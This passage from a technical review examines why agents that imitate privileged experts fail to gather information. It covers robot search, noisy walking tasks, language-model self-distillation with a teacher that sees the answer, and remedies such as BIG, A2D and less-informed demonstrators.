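On the bookshelf, the AAWR policy first moved the camera back to take in several shelves, then scanned from the bottom up and approached the toy once it came into view. The programmed sweep scored higher on search in two of the four tasks, but it needed three to seven times as many steps. π0 on its own searched poorly in three of the tasks. It has no memory, so it can't keep track of where it has already looked.

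The cloning results in this table are probably not further evidence of the imitation gap, because the cloned policies learned from the same demonstrations as AAWR, and those demonstrations contained searches. In the hardest task, 94% of the demonstrations led to a successful grasp, but the cloned policy succeeded only 15% of the time, probably because about 50 demonstrations were too few to learn from. The real-robot tests therefore show that a robot can use reward and a few dozen demonstrations to learn to look, while only the simulated task shows what happens when a robot copies an expert that has no need to look.

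### When a privileged expert is worth copying

Many walking robots have been trained to imitate privileged experts, and they often work well. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) help explain why in *To Distill or Decide?*, which studies simulated bodies that walk or run. The expert sees the exact state, while the imitator sees only the last few camera images. Those few images usually show how fast a leg is moving, which a single image can't. The imitator can therefore recover most of the hidden state from the images it already receives, and has little need to seek out more information.

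When the body moved exactly as commanded, a policy trained with DAgger did better than reinforcement learning from images in all three tasks and took less computing time. Plain cloning kept up on the easiest task but not on the two harder ones. The researchers then added random noise to the motors, and the advantage of reinforcement learning over DAgger tended to grow with the noise. Giving the DAgger policy more past images didn't help it.

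Their theory explains the role of noise with a simple model in which each observation misidentifies the state with a small probability δ. Suppose δ is 10% and the hidden state is either "left" or "right". If the state stays fixed for 50 steps, the agent can combine its observations, and by always acting on the likelier answer it averages about 0.28 mistakes over the whole run. If the state is redrawn randomly before each step, old observations are useless and the agent averages 5 mistakes.

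Song and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. When movement is predictable, an ideal copy with full memory loses at most a constant multiple of δ in reward, however long the task. When movement is random, the difference between the expert's behaviour and any copy's can grow in proportion to δ times the number of steps. Reinforcement learning can't remove the noise either, but unlike the copy, it can learn caution by choosing actions that do less harm when the guess about the state is wrong.

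They also found that the best expert for a task isn't always the best one to copy. When the imitator faced a fixed amount of motor noise, experts trained with more noise than that were better teachers. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid body and modest for a dog. An expert trained with more noise behaves similarly in similar states, so the imitator loses less when it can't tell those states apart. Nguyen and colleagues saw a comparable benefit from a more careful driving expert.

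None of these tasks requires information gathering, and Song and colleagues state that their conditions exclude tasks that do. If the observations nearly reveal the state whatever the agent does, the agent has little to gain from seeking more information. The success of privileged experts in walking robots is therefore compatible with the failures in the dark mazes.

### Language models taught by a copy that has the answer

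Many developers now train language models by on-policy self-distillation. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, a copy of the same model with the worked solution in its prompt, gives probabilities for each next word. The student learns to match them. Hossain and colleagues proved that the best student matches the teacher's average over the solutions it can't see, and *PAST* contains an example of a teacher that always succeeds but teaches its student nothing. The same paper also includes a proof that if the teacher's changes, once averaged, make success more likely, a small enough step towards the teacher helps the student. In maths, unlike in the robot cases, the problem usually determines the solution, so a strong enough student could work out what the teacher knows. To test how far a small model fell short of this, Hossain and colleagues had it continue attempts that had ended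 in a wrong answer. It recovered in 77% of cases with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%, so the solution helped most where the student was least able to work it out.

In a maths problem, the closest thing to gathering information is stopping to check. Researchers usually measure this by counting words such as "wait", "check" and "perhaps"; *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) uses a list of ten. A model that is given the answer has less need for these words. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) measures "forks", the points where the reasoning could branch. Detailed privileged information cut the median fork rate from about 8.3% to 3.5% in a model trained to reason at length, but hardly changed it in a model trained to follow instructions. *Why Does Self-Distillation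 (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that students can lose expressions of uncertainty too, and warns that they may then give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. The loss may also make them worse at maths. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained two models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written without such expressions. Scores on a 30-problem competition test fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, losses of only two and four problems. The experiment did not involve a privileged teacher.

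The most careful comparison weakens the case that a lack of checking explains the harm. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning. Every version made the teacher less likely to write words like "wait" and "check". But this happened both when the student learned from its short answers, which raised its accuracy, and when it learned from long reasoning, which lowered its accuracy. Removing or reducing the training signal at those words changed the student's use of them by about 1% or less and didn't improve its accuracy. Much of the benefit of training also appeared when the teacher had no solution. In one model, accuracy rose by 1.8 points without a solution and by 3.1 points with a polished one.

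The direct evidence on language models is thin. These studies count words that often accompany checking, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything or check its work without writing it. They also use maths problems, where the model has nobody to ask and nothing to look up. Language models that use tools would be a closer match to the robots, but *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) leaves them out of its review, although it describes them as one of the field's two largest branches. A direct test would train a coding assistant to copy a teacher that already knew what was in a user's files, and count how often the assistant opened a file or asked a question before changing the code.

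## What must be added before an imitator gathers information

Asking the user a question takes up their time, so a coding assistant should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. A teacher that already knows the answer never has to make this decision, so the assistant can't learn from its examples when to ask.

### What the recordings leave out

In the tiger-and-treasure problem with perfect hearing, an agent that listens first earns 9 and one that guesses averages −45. If the penalty for listening were 60 instead of 1, listening first would earn −50 and guessing would be better. As with the variants of Poisoned Doors, the expert acts identically in both versions, so no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can choose correctly in both.

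One response is to infer the expert's goals instead of copying its actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods find rewards that would explain an expert's choices. From the tiger recordings, a learner can learn that finding the gold is better than meeting the tiger, and then plan for itself, allowing for what it doesn't know. But the plan depends on the penalty for listening, and the expert's choices show only that this penalty is greater than zero. They also don't show how bad meeting the tiger is, just as the Frozen Lake demonstrations don't show how bad it is to fall through the ice.

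An expert that made mistakes would reveal more. Under the noise model described earlier, an expert that listens 27% of the time has a listening penalty about equal to its noise level α. The engineer would have to know α to calculate the penalty, because doubling both would leave the listening rate unchanged.

### Planning with inferred rewards

Vuorio and colleagues add the missing penalty as an assumption. Their three-phase method, BIG (Bayesian solution to the imitation gap), needs recordings of experts and a simulator of the task, but the simulator doesn't have to give rewards.

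The first phase infers rewards from the recordings. BIG describes each state by a list of features and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. For any set of weights, it can calculate how likely an expert would be to take each recorded action. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions likely, without moving too far from the engineer's initial guess. This produces a posterior over the weights, which BIG approximates with a bell curve centered on the most probable weights.

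In this phase, the learner also has to infer what each expert knew. The recordings show what was behind the opened door, so the learner can work out which door was safe in each run and see that the experts always chose the gold. A learner that ignored the tiger's position would see experts open each door half the time and might conclude that they didn't care which one they opened.

Vuorio and colleagues tested this step separately, in a task with two routes to a reward of 2. One route has no penalty and the other has a penalty of 1. The expert takes the penalty-free route when it can, but a hidden condition usually closes it, so the expert takes the penalised route most of the time. A learner that ignored the hidden condition inferred rewards that didn't distinguish the two routes, and the resulting policy didn't take the penalty-free route even when it was open. When the learner allowed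 for the hidden condition, its policy did as well as one trained on the true rewards.

The second phase sets the penalty for exploring. Many different rewards can explain the same recordings, and inverse reinforcement learning may give an equally low reward to every state the expert never visits. Listening could then look as bad as meeting the tiger, which would make guessing the right plan. To prevent this, the engineer lists the states in which the agent may explore and gives each of them a reward of

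k × r_max

where r_max is the highest reward in the task. BIG first rescales the inferred rewards to run from r_min to r_max, which are −100 and 10 in the tiger problem. The parameter k can therefore be anything from −10 up to 1, and the task's actual listening penalty of 1 corresponds to k = −0.1.

An engineer who is unsure of k can give a probability distribution for it, but only the mean affects the policy, because the agent never receives a reward from which it could learn more about k. The engineer also chooses r_min, which determines how bad the tiger is. Vuorio and colleagues call their bounds arbitrary, but say they reflect how undesirable failure is. So the engineer must supply both k and r_min, although the paper presents only the penalty for exploring as missing.

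In the third phase, the agent learns a policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator, using the rewards from the first two phases. The simulator draws a new hidden state for each run, and the agent chooses its actions based on its history. If training succeeds, the agent learns the Bayes-optimal policy for the assumed rewards. It then listens when listening raises its expected return, even though no expert did.

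### From guessing to listening for ever

Vuorio and colleagues tried a range of values for the mean of k in the tiger problem, with 85% hearing accuracy and ten random seeds. As k rose towards 1, the agent listened more and found the gold more often. At k = 1, a listen was worth as much as the gold, and the agent kept listening and never opened a door.

With the original payoffs and no discounting, we can calculate where the policy changes. As before, the agent opens a door once it has heard the tiger a set number of times more on one side than on the other. The last column gives its average return if the true penalty is 1, whatever penalty the engineer assumed.

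| Assumed penalty per listen | k | Best lead | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 38.5 | Below −3.85 | Guesses at once | −45 |
| 7.8 to 38.5 | −3.85 to −0.78 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 1.75 to 7.8 | −0.78 to −0.175 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.34 to 1.75 | −0.175 to −0.034 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 0.06 to 0.34 | −0.034 to −0.006 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Zero, or a bonus | 0 or more | Listens for ever | Falls without limit |

In this calculation, endless listening begins at k = 0, but in the experiment it began only at k = 1. This is probably because the experiment used inferred rewards, which can also give value to the state the agent reaches after opening a door. That value gives the agent a reason to stop listening even when each listen brings a small bonus.

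The engineer doesn't need to know the penalty for listening precisely. Any assumed value between 0.06 and 7.8, a more than hundredfold range, gives an average return of about 4 or more. The serious errors are assuming that listening has no penalty or that its penalty is nearly as large as the tiger's.

The researchers also tested BIG in a small maze, which the agent saw as an image from above. The agent could listen in any cell to learn which of two doors led to the gold. After it went through a door, the maze returned it to a nearby cell for another round. In the main test, k was 0.01, so each listen earned a hundredth of the reward for the gold. Listening still used up a step that the agent could have spent walking towards a door.

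Across eight random seeds, BIG's policy earned about as much as one trained on hand-written rewards. With the inferred rewards alone, the agent chose its first door at random. A range of values of k worked well, and values outside it made the agent listen too much or too little. The researchers compared BIG only with inverse reinforcement learning without the exploration prior, because most other remedies for the imitation gap need rewards during training.

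Vuorio and colleagues write that the problem "would not be solvable" without prior information about the cost of exploration. The two versions of the tiger problem support this claim for an expert that never explores. The table also shows that the prior can be rough, at least in a task where one mistake is far worse than several looks.

The researchers also admit that their tests made the problem easier. They specified which states the agent could explore. In larger tasks, they suggest, engineers might find such states by watching other policies that behave safely. They also used the exact posterior over the hidden state, which a practical system would have to learn to approximate, and assumed that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. For the fruit-picking robot, an engineer would have to list turning a fruit as a safe action and decide how much time or bruising to accept for it.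 The robot could then learn what turning reveals in a good simulator.

### Rewards during training

If the task gives rewards during training, the agent can try gathering information and measure how much reward it loses by doing so. Weihs and colleagues' adaptive weighting uses these rewards where the imitator can't reproduce the expert's actions, and copies the expert elsewhere. Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, set out conditions under which a learner can find its best policy from the expert's advice alone. For other tasks, they propose Elf Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), which also uses rewards. It did better than several strong baselines in MiniGrid and in VizDoom, a set of tasks based on a first-person video game.

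Both methods need a reward signal and many attempts. In an orchard, someone would have to check the ripeness of every fruit the robot picked. On a real frozen lake, a robot might have to fall through the ice to learn how bad that is. The agent must also happen to try the information-gathering action during training. It can easily press a light switch by chance, but it is much less likely to ask a useful question about a user's files that way.

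### An expert altered to suit the imitator

Warrington and colleagues change the expert so that it is safe to copy. Their method, adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), alternates between training the imitator to copy the expert, as in ordinary DAgger, and using reinforcement learning to adjust the expert so that the *imitator* earns a higher return by copying it.

In Tiger Door, the imitator's return rises from −54 to 2 if the expert goes to the button first. The updates therefore favour an expert that presses the button, even though the expert doesn't need the information. The aim is for the expert and the imitator to always act alike, so that the imitator loses nothing by not seeing what the expert sees.

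In both Tiger Door and Frozen Lake, A2D found the best policy for an agent with the imitator's limited view, using about as many environment steps as training a fully informed expert from scratch. A2D also trained the camera-equipped car that avoided the child behind the parked truck. It is more efficient than ordinary reinforcement learning from images because the trial-and-error updates apply to the expert, which doesn't use images.

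The method requires rewards and an expert that training can change, so it doesn't work with recordings of people or with a fixed shortest-path planner. Weihs and colleagues, who imitated such planners, gave this limitation as their reason for not using the method.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) changes the expert in a different way. During training, the teacher loses reward whenever its actions differ from its student's. In Tiger Door, the teacher would lose 4 points by detouring to the button, but the detour would remove the difference at the fork. Measured by KL divergence, that difference is log 2, or about 0.69, so the teacher would go to the button if the penalty were more than about 5.8 points per unit. With a smaller penalty, it would walk straight to the goal and the student would still have to guess.

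Language models allow a simpler alteration. In *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a privileged teacher corrects the mistakes of a language-model agent. The teacher is prompted to give general reasoning and to suggest actions that don't directly use its private information, because the learner couldn't produce actions that do. The teacher needs no retraining, but the method works only if it can set aside what it has read. A teacher that hides the answer also may not show how to find it, since that would require suggesting the search an uninformed agent should make.

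### Demonstrators who know no more than the imitator

Experts that lack the hidden information, like the people who searched homes for objects, demonstrate how to search. Their demonstrations also contain evidence about the penalty for gathering information. In the tiger problem, if the other payoffs are known, an expert that opens a door at a lead of three shows that its penalty for listening is probably between 0.34 and 1.75. A plain imitator doesn't need to estimate that penalty, because it can copy when the expert listens and when it stops.

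In the orchard, the pickers could choose fruit using only the robot's cameras. They would then have to turn borderline fruit to judge it, and the robot could learn to turn fruit by imitating them.

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision in Action*, built such a system for a two-armed robot. Its head camera sits on a third arm, which serves as a neck. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees only what this camera has recorded. To take an object out of a bag, the operator has to open the bag and move the camera to look inside. The researchers collected 125 to 260 demonstrations for each of three tasks and used behaviour cloning to train the robot both to move the camera and to handle objects. The robot's success rate was 45% higher than with a fixed chest camera and cameras on the wrists.

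All the policies in that comparison learned from the same demonstrations, so the result shows the benefit of a movable camera more than that of a less informed operator. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) gives more direct evidence. In one task, a robot has to choose which arm to use, but the cue isn't in its initial view. An operator who can see the scene directly doesn't need to move the robot's camera to find the cue. When the demonstrations included an active search, the trained policy's accuracy in choosing an arm rose from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

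Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hide information from the demonstrator even though the robot can see it. In one experiment, people steered a robot arm to put a peg into a hole of matching shape. The researchers masked the hole in the operators' video but kept the full images for training. They trained policies on two shapes and tested them on two new ones:

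| What the operator saw | Operator's success | Copy on a plus-shaped peg | Copy on an elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate visual noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy visual noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |

An operator who sees the hole can line up the peg by eye, but a robot that copies this has to recognise each new shape. If the operator can't see the hole, they have to try different positions and angles until the peg goes in, which also works for new shapes. A network trained on only two shapes may not know what to do with a third, even though the shape isn't hidden from the robot in the strict sense used so far.

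Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of reward in new tasks. It includes a term that grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information the demonstrator has about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving the information therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Limiting the information helps only if the demonstrator can still succeed. In the last row of the table, the operators often failed and their copies did much worse than with moderate noise.

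Limiting what a person knows can be difficult. Hu and colleagues describe good demonstrations of active looking as cumbersome and unnatural to collect. Xiong and colleagues needed a third robot arm, and software to prevent motion sickness caused by camera delay. A person who repeats a task may also learn where things are, so Zisselman and colleagues varied the robot's starting position. These methods don't help with existing recordings of people who could see or feel what the robot can't.

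Cleaning the data can remove searches even from new recordings. The Maniformer team found that policies trained on demonstrations with needless detours reproduced about 90% of the extra distance, and it recommends selecting demonstrations with short, smooth paths. But searching also lengthens the path, so a simple filter for efficiency would remove searches too. The team therefore advises engineers to keep movements that gather information.
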